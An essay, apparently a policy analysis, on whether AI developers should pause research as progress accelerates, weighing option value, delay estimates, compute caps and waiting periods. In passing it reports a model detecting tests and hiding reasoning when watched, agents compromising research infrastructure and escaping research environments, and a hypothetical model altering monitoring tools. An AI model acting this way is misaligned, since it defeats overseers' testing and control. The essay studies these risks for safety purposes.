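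Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Releases are weak evidence of the pace of a company's internal work because they reflect finished training, and Google could be holding back some research without announcing it. But nothing in its public behaviour suggests that these signs have made it more cautious.

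### Has anyone slowed down because of acceleration alone?

The closest example is Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, during which it keeps a new model out of capabilities research. The rule applies to every model that raises the frontier, however fast research is moving. This makes it easier to follow, since nobody has to agree on how fast Anthropic is progressing before it takes effect. But faster progress will not lengthen the wait unless Anthropic changes the rule. The rule is also so new that there is no public record of how Anthropic behaves when it has to hold back a promising model.

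The timing suggests that evidence of acceleration had some influence. Amodei announced the rule less than four weeks after METR published its estimate and 20 days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But he was also campaigning for a law with a much longer waiting period, and he presented Anthropic's measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". A company might adopt a short waiting period to demonstrate its principles even if its research had not sped up.

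The pretraining delay is even weaker evidence. Amodei attributes it to security and alignment, which would be good reasons to wait at any rate of progress. Acceleration could have made that work more urgent, but there is no public record of when Anthropic made the decision or what data its leaders were looking at, and both would be needed to show that acceleration caused the delay.

OpenAI's behaviour in late summer suggests that its leaders were responding mainly to security problems. In August, the company named rapid progress in its internal research as one reason to strengthen its safeguards. But it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. Three days later, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few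 days. In the same document, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Resuming work just as it published its strongest evidence of acceleration makes sense if the company thought it had fixed the security problems behind the pause, but not if acceleration had been the reason for it.

Companies may have slowed down over acceleration without telling anyone. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced its role in it, so OpenAI had little choice but to explain what had happened. But no outsider would notice if a company kept a new model out of its research for a month because progress was going too fast. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model and restored it before the public heard anything. But companies now get public credit for restraint, which gives them a reason to announce it. A few unannounced slowdowns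 are plausible, but there have probably not been many.

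## Can a pause be undone, and what is it worth to keep the choice open?

Several of the slowdowns of 2026, including OpenAI's hold on its largest training run, ended within weeks. The argument for slowing down on weak evidence depends on this ability to restart. If restarting is easy, a developer that pauses loses a little time but can decide later, when it knows more. In the 1970s, economists studying forests worked out how much the chance to decide later is worth.

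### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving land and developing it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who preserves a forest this year can still build next year, but one who builds can't get the forest back. If better information about the forest's value will arrive later, preserving the forest has a benefit beyond this year's trees, because the planner can still act on that information. Economists call this extra benefit option value. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible action too often, even if they don't mind risk.

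Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to companies deciding when to buy equipment or develop products. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories have the same mathematical form. Let *A* and *B* be the payoffs from two choices that someone could make later, and let E mean the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then

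option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The first term is the average payoff if you learn the truth before choosing, and the second is the payoff if you commit today to whichever choice looks better on average. Learning the truth can't leave you worse off, because you can still make the choice you would have made anyway. Option value is therefore never negative, and a reversible choice is worth more than its immediate payoff whenever new information might change the decision.

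Waiting can still be a mistake, because it also has downsides. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a company should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

In these examples, the irreversible step is building something, but a frontier developer may take such a step just by carrying on as usual. Fisher and Hanemann analysed a problem of this kind, the pollution of a lake, in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986). If the authorities control the pollution and then learn that the lake was never in danger, they can let it resume, but if they do nothing and the lake passes a point of no return, later controls won't bring it back.

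### A pause with a test at the end

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to use a much stronger model for its research. In this invented example, the model has a 90% chance of being safe, which would make going ahead worth +100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, which would make it worth −1,500. On average, going ahead is worth 90 − 150 = −60, so a developer that had to decide today should not do it.

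Now suppose the developer can pause, which loses it 10, and run a test that is always right. Nine times in ten, the model passes and the developer gains 100. Otherwise the developer abandons the model and gains nothing. The average is 90 − 10 = +80, far better than going ahead or giving up.

Real tests miss some dangerous models. If the test catches only half of them, there is a 5% chance that a dangerous one gets through, for an expected loss of 75. The pause is then worth 90 − 75 − 10 = 5. If pausing also causes a permanent loss of 30, perhaps because customers leave for good, the total falls to −25, and the developer would do better to abandon the model at once.

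| Choice (all figures invented) | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | +100 | −1,500 | −60 |
| Never go ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause for a perfect test | +90 | −10 | +80 |
| Pause for a test that catches half | +90 | −10 if caught, −1,510 if missed | +5 |
| The same pause with a permanent loss of 30 | +60 | −40 if caught, −1,540 if missed | −25 |
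| Pause, then go ahead whatever the test shows | +90 | −1,510 | −70 |

The pause is valuable only to the extent that the developer learns something and can recover what the pause loses. A pause that loses 10 is better than giving up only if the test catches at least 47% of dangerous models. With the permanent loss of 30, the test has to catch at least 67%. If the half-reliable test also gave false alarms on one safe model in ten, the +5 would become −4.

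There are good reasons to doubt that today's tests would catch most dangers. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that, around half the time, OpenAI's Astra detected that it was being tested. Testers also found that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A developer therefore can't assume that the tests miss few dangers, though these findings don't show that they miss half.

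A developer can also use a pause to make the model safer. If two weeks of repairs cut the chance of danger from 10% to 5%, the pause would be worth 95 − 75 − 10 = +10, even without a test. Repairs are better than the test alone because they make half of the models that would have been dangerous useful, whereas the test only lets the developer identify and abandon them.

Option value can change the decision even when going ahead has a positive average payoff. If the chance of danger were 5% from the start, going ahead at once would be worth +20 on average, so a developer who looked only at that figure would go ahead. But pausing for a perfect test would be worth +85. Henry identified the error of ignoring this option, which an optimistic company could easily make.

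Still, option value is a refinement, and other numbers may matter more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes work by Bulte and colleagues (2002) on tropical forests in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than how the forest was valued. Similarly, the value of going ahead in the example differs by 80 points between the two estimates of danger, 10% and 5%, and that is more than would be lost in most pauses.

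### What a company gets back

The technical side of a pause is easy to reverse. A company can restore its staff's access to a model by changing permissions. It can continue an interrupted training run from the last checkpoint, and a run that hasn't started is only delayed. Managers can also move researchers from safety work back to their old projects.

Computing time is harder to recover, because nobody can store an unused hour on a chip. But chips rarely need to stand idle, because developers can use them for other models, as happened when OpenAI restricted Astra, although this weakens the slowdown.

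A company that pauses can recover only part of the lead it loses. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller-scale research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

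A company may be unable to fully undo a pause because some of the people it loses may not come back. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and the best researchers, and staff who leave during a pause may stay away after it ends. Fisher and Hanemann found a similar problem in polluted lakes, where trout may fail to return even when the water is nearly as clean as before, because another species has taken their place. A business that has rebuilt its software around a competitor's model might also be hard to win back.

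Anthropic's history suggests that a permanent loss need not be crippling. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company had delayed releasing the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that he thought this had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic couldn't regain the chance to launch first. But in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News describes as the largest stock market listing in history. One success doesn't show that delays do little harm, since we are less likely to hear from companies that paused and failed.

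### What a company can't call back

If someone steals a model's weights, the company can't delete the copy. Tightening security afterwards doesn't stop the thief from running the model, removing its safeguards or training it further. A pause before training, like the one Anthropic announced in November, at least gives the company time to improve its security before the more powerful weights exist.

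Algorithmic ideas are even harder to contain. Someone may be able to explain an important training method in a short conversation, and a company can't take it back once rivals have learned it. If automated research finds such methods faster than the company can secure them, continuing at full speed may help everyone else catch up.

The hardest case is a misaligned model that has already worked inside the company. Staff can shut it down, but by then it may have written code, changed monitoring tools or helped prepare the data for its successor. Engineers would have to find every harmful change, and they might be relying on similar models to do it. There is no public evidence that a model has permanently compromised a developer in this way, but OpenAI's agents did compromise part of its research infrastructure in July, so the possibility is not far-fetched.

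These losses may fall on people outside the industry, unlike most of the harms of pausing. The clear exception is losing the lead to a less careful rival, which could put everyone at risk.

Both pausing and continuing therefore risk permanent losses, as do delay and action on climate change. The OECD notes that a government that delays action on global warming avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming that occurs in the meantime may be permanent. It is too simple to treat pauses as reversible and progress as irreversible. A developer needs to ask how much it would permanently lose either way, and how likely each loss is.

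A pause also does nothing by itself about the models a company already uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of running the current one. Stopping development removes the first danger for as long as the pause lasts, but the current model can still cause harm every month that it runs. If Anthropic delays pretraining while an existing model works unsupervised on its systems, the company keeps open the choice of whether to train a stronger model, but may be losing another choice because of what the existing model does. When existing models are the source of the worry, this is a reason to restrict them as well as pause training.

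### When you learn only by going ahead

A developer may be able to learn some facts only by continuing its research, because nobody can examine the behaviour of a model that hasn't been built. If the main uncertainty is whether today's alignment methods will work on the next generation of models, the developer may learn very little by waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, dealt with the same objection in environmental economics. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, which strengthens the case for some development. But a botanist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Even when drilling is the only way to learn, a few exploratory wells may be enough.

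Developers can get much of the information they need without training stronger models. During OpenAI's pause in September, teams of existing agents found ways out of its research environments, which the company then repaired. Researchers can also study how today's models deceive people or get around monitors.

A small training run may show how a new method changes a model's behaviour before the company spends months on a large one. Small runs are not always good guides, because some abilities may appear only at larger scale. If the developer trains the full-sized model and then waits, it can learn about that model but takes on the danger of creating it. Delaying pretraining avoids that danger, but the developer learns less about the next generation.

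The objection is strongest as an argument about timing. A developer can't pause for ever without giving up, so it might prefer to save the pause until the models are more capable and it can learn more from them. Gan's model allows for this, since safety research may become more productive later. But the earlier models would go unprotected, and a late pause can't repair harm already done. The developer would also have to recognise the right moment when it came, and Anthropic has admitted that it noticed one significant acceleration only afterwards.

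### Stored-up progress

A pause might also make later progress faster. A developer may accumulate more chips and unused ideas during the pause, and it can use them all at once when it resumes. People in AI policy call this stored-up potential an overhang.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, a store of unused resources or advances that could be put to use later. They were responding to Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Under such a limit, researchers could keep inventing better algorithms that nobody was allowed to use in full. Moving chips to safety work creates an overhang of computing power, since a company can move them back. A waiting period creates an overhang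 of capability, because a better model is ready but unused. Stored ideas can also leak and speed up the rivals of the company that held back.

Gan's model suggests how large the effect could be. It assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months, and that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. If the lab instead pauses research for the first 12 months and then puts its usual share of chips back into it, research restarts with four times the computing power and at double the original speed. Gan's equations then imply that the lab makes the same progress in about 11 months and finishes only about 5 months late.

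A manager who worries about the company's lead would be pleased to recover 7 of the 12 months, but someone who wanted the pause for safety would be less pleased, because the company would go through the most dangerous period faster than if it had never stopped. The more completely a company can make up for lost progress, the less its pause delays anything, so "we can always catch up" is a weaker argument for pausing than it seems.

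The lab doesn't have to catch up, though. In Gan's model, after a year's wait it could repeat its original research at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It would finish the full 12 months late, but could use the freed computing power for safety research. Gan also models a more extreme plan, in which the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops at the old pace while keeping every spare chip on safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. But customers would get nothing for two years, and the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, not from data. The model suggests that a company that wants its pause to make a difference should also limit its pace afterwards.

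A more serious objection to a long national pause is overhang, the build-up of computing power while AI software stands still. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes a deal in which the United States and China stop improving AI software around 2030 but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that by 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power. If the deal then collapsed, a runaway improvement in AI software could happen about 25 times faster than it would have before. Forethought thinks this matters a great deal if the risk of disaster was about 10% and a shortage of chips would have prevented runaway progress, but little if disaster was almost certain anyway.

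At the growth rate in Gan's model, a company that paused for six weeks would have about 17% more computing power at the end, not 100 times more. Even with unused ideas added, the extra speed would probably be modest. Larsen and colleagues add that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained first, and that the company can avoid using it all at once by lifting the limits gradually. They therefore still favour Pachocki's limits, preferably with restrictions on unused algorithms too.

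### Designing a pause that can end

Option value comes from being able to act on what you learn, and a badly designed pause can destroy it. In the example, a developer that pauses but intends to go ahead whatever the test shows gets −70, the worst result in the table, because it bears the loss from pausing and then ignores what it learned. If a developer pauses without knowing how to restart, and the pause continues until the project dies, it ends up 10 worse off than if it had given up on the first day.

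A fixed end date keeps a pause from drifting on, but it works best if developers use it to decide whether to restart instead of restarting automatically. In their work on lakes, Fisher and Hanemann explain that information usually arrives in stages, so a planner who reconsiders at each stage does at least as well as one who settles the whole schedule at the start. Anthropic's pretraining delay, with its review in January, follows this pattern.

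Without restart criteria, however, a review of whether to end a pause could come down to how impatient people are to resume. Good criteria would specify tests that the company could either pass or fail. For instance, it might require that an outside team fail to steal a dummy set of weights, or that its monitors catch a certain share of previously unseen attacks. The company should write these criteria down before the pause begins, when nobody yet knows which result would be convenient. If the pause is a response to acceleration, the company also needs to show that its safety work can keep pace once research resumes.

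Safety work has to continue during the pause, and it needs access to the best models and plenty of chips. A developer that stops all work keeps its choices open for a few weeks but learns nothing in that time. In Gan's model, safety knowledge also protects later AI models, so some of the benefit outlasts the pause. How much depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

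Small test runs help the developer learn about the next generation of models without committing to it, and they keep its engineers in practice. The runs need a size limit, because a series of ever-larger tests would amount to resuming the research. They can also be the first steps of a gradual restart, in which the developer trains a slightly larger model, checks it against its criteria, and increases the scale only if the model still meets them. This avoids releasing all the stored-up progress at once.

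## How much time does each kind of slowdown buy?

The most detailed estimates of how far a slowdown delays AI come from the AI Futures Project, which simulates AI research on a computer. Its model starts with computing power and labour, both human and AI. Researchers use these to find better software, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software and more computing power make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research. The project can add a rule, such as a waiting period, and see how much later the simulated company reaches certain milestones:

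- Automated Coder: companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can do nearly all white-collar work.

Lifland published the project's estimates for Anthropic's measures on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei announced them. A day later, Gould and Bostock used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

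| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
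| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges. For the longer waiting period, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock's results are consistent with his, but only weakly confirm them because both come from the same model. The estimates are also of little use for predicting what happens if a close rival doesn't wait, since the rival might then automate its research first.

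The project's forecast dates have shifted by much more than the length of any of these delays. In December 2025, its model forecast the Automated Coder around May 2031 and superintelligence around July 2034, according to the Japanese technology writer 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. By November 2026, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected the "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which adds that many premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little under 50%, lower than the project's own estimate.

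If the dates are wrong, the delays aren't necessarily equally wrong, because each delay is the difference between two simulations with the same starting assumptions. But the delays do depend on the speed of progress. If Naam is right that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, a waiting period would probably gain less time than the table suggests, and would also be less necessary.

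### Checking the 14-day estimate by hand

Häggström makes a simpler calculation, assuming that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each one. The company would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He regards this as optimistic, partly because fewer than six generations may be left.

The simulated delay is shorter because research continues with older models during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did (an invented figure). In 14 days with the older model, the company does work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so each wait delays it by less than five days. Over six generations, that adds up to 28 days, the same as Lifland's four weeks for white-collar work. If each model doubled the speed of research, the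 total would be 42 days. The company would lose the full 84 days only if research stopped during each wait.

The exact match with Lifland is luck, but the same method gives 120 days for a 60-day wait, close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days. The simulation's results are therefore about what you would expect from a few plausible assumptions.

Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate compared with abandoning the whole project, which Anthropic could also do, though he says he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life. Lifland calls the same 14 days "non-negligible" because he compares them with carrying on at full speed. He also thinks the practice is useful, although he wants a pause as well.

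Gould and Bostock judge the proposal by Amodei's own standard, an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. Even the 60-day wait he wants the law to require would add only about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, adding a full year would require a wait of nearly six months. Westover (2026) proposes a wait of that length in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, another post from the AI Futures Project.

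### Why a late training run delays so little

Delaying Anthropic's next big training run by six weeks could delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This is partly because final training runs are a small part of the research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that they use only about 10% of a company's research compute. During the delay, the company can keep using the other 90% and put the chips reserved for the run to other uses.

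During those six weeks, researchers can improve the current model through reinforcement learning and test better training methods. The run that starts in January benefits from what they learn, so the company's next model, though later, should be better than the one the November run would have produced.

By the earlier arithmetic, if the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, six weeks without it would lose the company 14 days of progress. An estimate of two or three days implies that the company recovers most of that loss. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. One possible reason is that a simulation may treat training as continuous, whereas a company sometimes has to start a new model from scratch to use a better design.

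A waiting period for every new model has more effect than a single pretraining delay, which interrupts the feedback loop only once. Each waiting period slows the research that would have produced the next model, so later models arrive later too.

Amodei may be right that six weeks matters in a race between companies, because customers could get the new model that much later. But a pretraining delay is an expensive way to put off dangerous capabilities if a company loses six weeks of sales to delay them by a few days. The delay makes more sense for its stated purpose of improving security and alignment.

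### Caps on research compute

A large cut in research compute could buy far more time. In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures model, a company that kept only a tenth of its research compute progressed about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. This assumes the company cuts compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs by the same proportion, and its computing power then stays fixed. If the cut came two years before the Automated Coder milestone, the median slowdown would be closer to five times.

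The slowdown is about six times rather than ten because researchers with a tenth of the chips can keep their most useful experiments. Suppose they find improvements a quarter as fast (another invented figure). The company also has fewer chips for training, so it needs better software to reach the same capability. If it takes 6.3 times as long with a tenth of the chips, it does only 63% as much computation and needs software 1.58 times as efficient. If further improvements become harder to find in the same proportion, research slows by another factor of 1.58. The total slowdown is 4 × 1.58, or about 6.3.

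A cap that rises over time has a much weaker effect. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than you might expect. If research compute doubles every six months, a company that gives up half of it and lets the rest grow as before is six months behind its original compute schedule.

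Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked at what happens when computing power grows more slowly. They studied METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model,

growth rate of time horizon = *k* × growth rate of research compute

where *k* is a constant estimated from past data. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too, and a cap that never rose would eventually stop their growth.

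As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family were trained in nearly the same way, so most of the difference between them came from computing power. The relationship was close to what the theory predicts, but it weakened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

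They then used OpenAI's projections, in which growth in compute slows after about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

These long delays depend on the contested assumption that only experimental computing power limits the discovery of better algorithms. Under that assumption, automated researchers add nothing unless they get more chips. This rules out runaway software improvement on a fixed stock of chips, which is what many people want a slowdown to prevent. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and their forecasts apply only while no such runaway is under way.

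The AI Futures model includes AI labour, but it also treats experiments on chips as the main limit once AI does most of the research. If automated researchers could learn much more from each experiment, both models would overstate how much a cap would slow progress. A tenfold cut would still probably buy more time than a 60-day wait, but the sixfold slowdown is much less certain than the simple calculation suggests.

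### Caps compared with waiting periods

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares two plans. The first would require a company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The second would let a company use an AI model in its research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

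A waiting period before a company can use its new models slows research more as progress speeds up. Suppose AI's contribution to research speed doubles every 120 days at first and every 30 days later (both figures are invented). A company limited to models at least 60 days old would work at about 71% of full speed in the first period and 25% in the second. A fixed cut in compute would slow the company by roughly the same factor throughout. Because the early stages take longer, most of the delay from that cut would come early.

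During the waiting period, a new model is barred from the research that produces its successor, so it also can't sabotage that research or make the successor share its aims. With a nine-month wait, a company would probably release a model to the public before using it internally, which would give outsiders time to find its faults. A 14-day wait is unlikely to give them enough time.

A cap is simpler to check because chips are physical and their use leaves records. An auditor enforcing a waiting period has to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Westover would accept either approach or both as a stopgap. He suggests cutting research compute to zero or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or barring any model made after January 2026 from use in research. That ban would grow stricter each month because the permitted models would keep getting older.

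A cap also frees chips that a company can use for safety research or to serve paying customers. A waiting period leaves capability researchers with their chips and only takes away their newest AI assistant. A month gained through a cap may therefore allow more safety work than a month gained through a waiting period.

### When is a month worth most?

Safety researchers probably achieve the most shortly before models become dangerous. The essay on designing slowdowns calls this period the critical window. Models at that point are similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them, and capable enough to do much of the safety work.

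A slowdown lengthens the window only if it is in force while models pass through it. A short pause beforehand delays the window without lengthening it. Suppose the window would last from January to June 2028. A six-month pause in 2027 would move it to the second half of 2028, but researchers would still have only six months. They might have less if the company had built up unused chips and ideas during the pause.

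This weakens the case for slowing down at the first signs of acceleration, because those signs may appear well before the window. A company that stops for six weeks at that point may use up some of its lead when extra time is worth relatively little. The essay also warns against stopping completely inside the window, because researchers may run out of useful things to learn from the current models while thieves have longer to steal them.

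But nobody knows exactly when the window opens. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as you thought. The AI Futures Project warns that if developers wait for the Automated Coder, AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has arrived. Starting early also gives companies and auditors practice before they have to impose severe limits.

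Security could favour slowing down early or later. A company that slows down early has less capable models for a spy to steal while its defences are weak. A company that continues for a while may get AI that is better at securing its systems, and could then pause to use that AI. Westover accepts that this might work, but the company would have to avoid a serious theft in the meantime.

The project's members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but all of them support trying moderate measures immediately. They are confident that an aggressive slowdown would be right at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, and their median dates for it ranged from 2027 to 2030 when they wrote.

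A standing waiting period suits this uncertainty better than a single early pause, because nobody has to identify the critical window first. It slows research only a little when new models are hardly better than old ones, and more as they improve faster. A company can reasonably adopt a waiting period on weak evidence of acceleration. Fourteen days may be enough to establish the practice, but the company would need a longer wait to gain much time during the critical window.

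### What safety work could use the time?

Westover wants companies to use a slowdown to secure their systems against hostile states, work on alignment and develop a science of risk assessment. Companies can do some of the security work in weeks. OpenAI, for example, found and repaired many weaknesses during its 11-day pause. Protecting against a determined state is much harder, so a few weeks would at best be a start.

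Risk assessment needs new ideas as well as time. According to Westover, nobody knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A two-month delay might give researchers time for a useful experiment, but there is little reason to expect them to solve this problem by a deadline.

Alignment may take even longer. A 60- to 90-day waiting period gains two months, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, let alone the many years Lifland thinks necessary. Those months could still be valuable if researchers used them to fix a specific fault in the next model.

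People outside the AI developers could use the time too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the government to help build defences against disruption from AI. It estimates that AI's cybersecurity abilities double every five months. At that rate, a two-month delay would postpone less than half a doubling, so it would help most if defenders already knew what they had to repair.

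### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Safety research can also make models more capable, so any slowdown that exempts it still leaves room for capabilities to advance. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of Anthropic's waiting period, objects that the company decides for itself which work is exempt.

The leak matters more when the limit is strict. In the 14-day example, if a fifth of capability research passed as safety work and used the new model, the total delay would fall from 28 days to about 22. But when a company may spend only 5% of its compute on capabilities, a small leak from the 25% it spends on safety can double the compute that effectively goes to capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes a leak of this size in its estimates.

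Removing the exemption would make the rule easier to enforce but would also stop safety researchers from using the newest models. In the case of a waiting period, the project would prefer to keep the exemption unless it proves too complicated or too easy to abuse.

To discourage companies from using safety compute for capabilities, the project prefers to make them publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities would then pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The project therefore suggests some exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design, with auditors who can see the full records. It would start by requiring companies to devote about 5% of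 their compute to this published safety work, a share small enough to tolerate even if all of it ended up improving capabilities.

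## What does a developer lose by slowing alone, and does a lead change the answer?

OpenAI has given a figure for only one of its precautions in 2026, the monitoring it introduced in August. It estimates that this monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies widely by type of work. With a fixed number of chips, a team that must also run the monitoring on them can do about a sixth less work. The effect on the whole company could be much smaller. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing power the system covers. If it covered a quarter, the monitoring would add 5% to the total. OpenAI said it would absorb the cost rather than charge customers.

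That burden comes from a safeguard and continues after training resumes. OpenAI has given no figures for the effects of the slowdowns themselves. In August, it wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later described the September pause as a real competitive cost. The main loss may have been time rather than money. Experts interviewed by Forlini estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company that has committed hundreds of billions to AI infrastructure.

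That lost time did not obviously hurt OpenAI's next model, Astra, which it released on 3 September after the two-week training pause. In its first 12 days, Astra accounted for 7.7% of all spending on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service through which developers pay for models from many companies. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released two days earlier at the same price, accounted for 3.7%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. But Altman had said that the pause would affect later releases, so Astra's early sales are weak evidence of the pause's full effect.

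### Four months without Mythos

The largest loss that any developer claims to have accepted for safety in 2026 came from a delayed release. According to Amodei's account, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

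Anthropic had a big lead in programming and perhaps a small one overall. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compares the scores Anthropic published in April with those of its rivals. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming, Mythos Preview scored 77.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Mythos led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 94.5 to 94.3. Naam placed the models on Epoch's index and found that Mythos had moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi notes that Greenblatt doubts this comparison means much.

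Commercial damage is hard to find in the available data. In April, with Mythos still off the market, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in an index of American business customers compiled by Ramp, a payments company. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) reports that 34.4% of businesses paid for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI, and attributes the rise to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ramp's customers include many technology start-ups that already favoured Anthropic, so the index probably overstates Anthropic's share. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic received at least 61% of spending every month from December to August.

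That run includes June, when Anthropic had to withdraw its best models. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* reports that Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after an American export control order of 12 June, and that the restrictions ended later that month. A couple of weeks without those models evidently didn't drive customers away from Anthropic.

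Anthropic might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, though it may not have had the computing power to sell much of it. R&D World thinks a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision to restrict the model, and if so, Anthropic gave up less than Amodei's account implies. More importantly, Anthropic's researchers had Mythos while customers waited, so the episode is evidence about what a company loses by delaying a product, but not about how quickly it would fall behind if it slowed its research.

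### Google's gains in November

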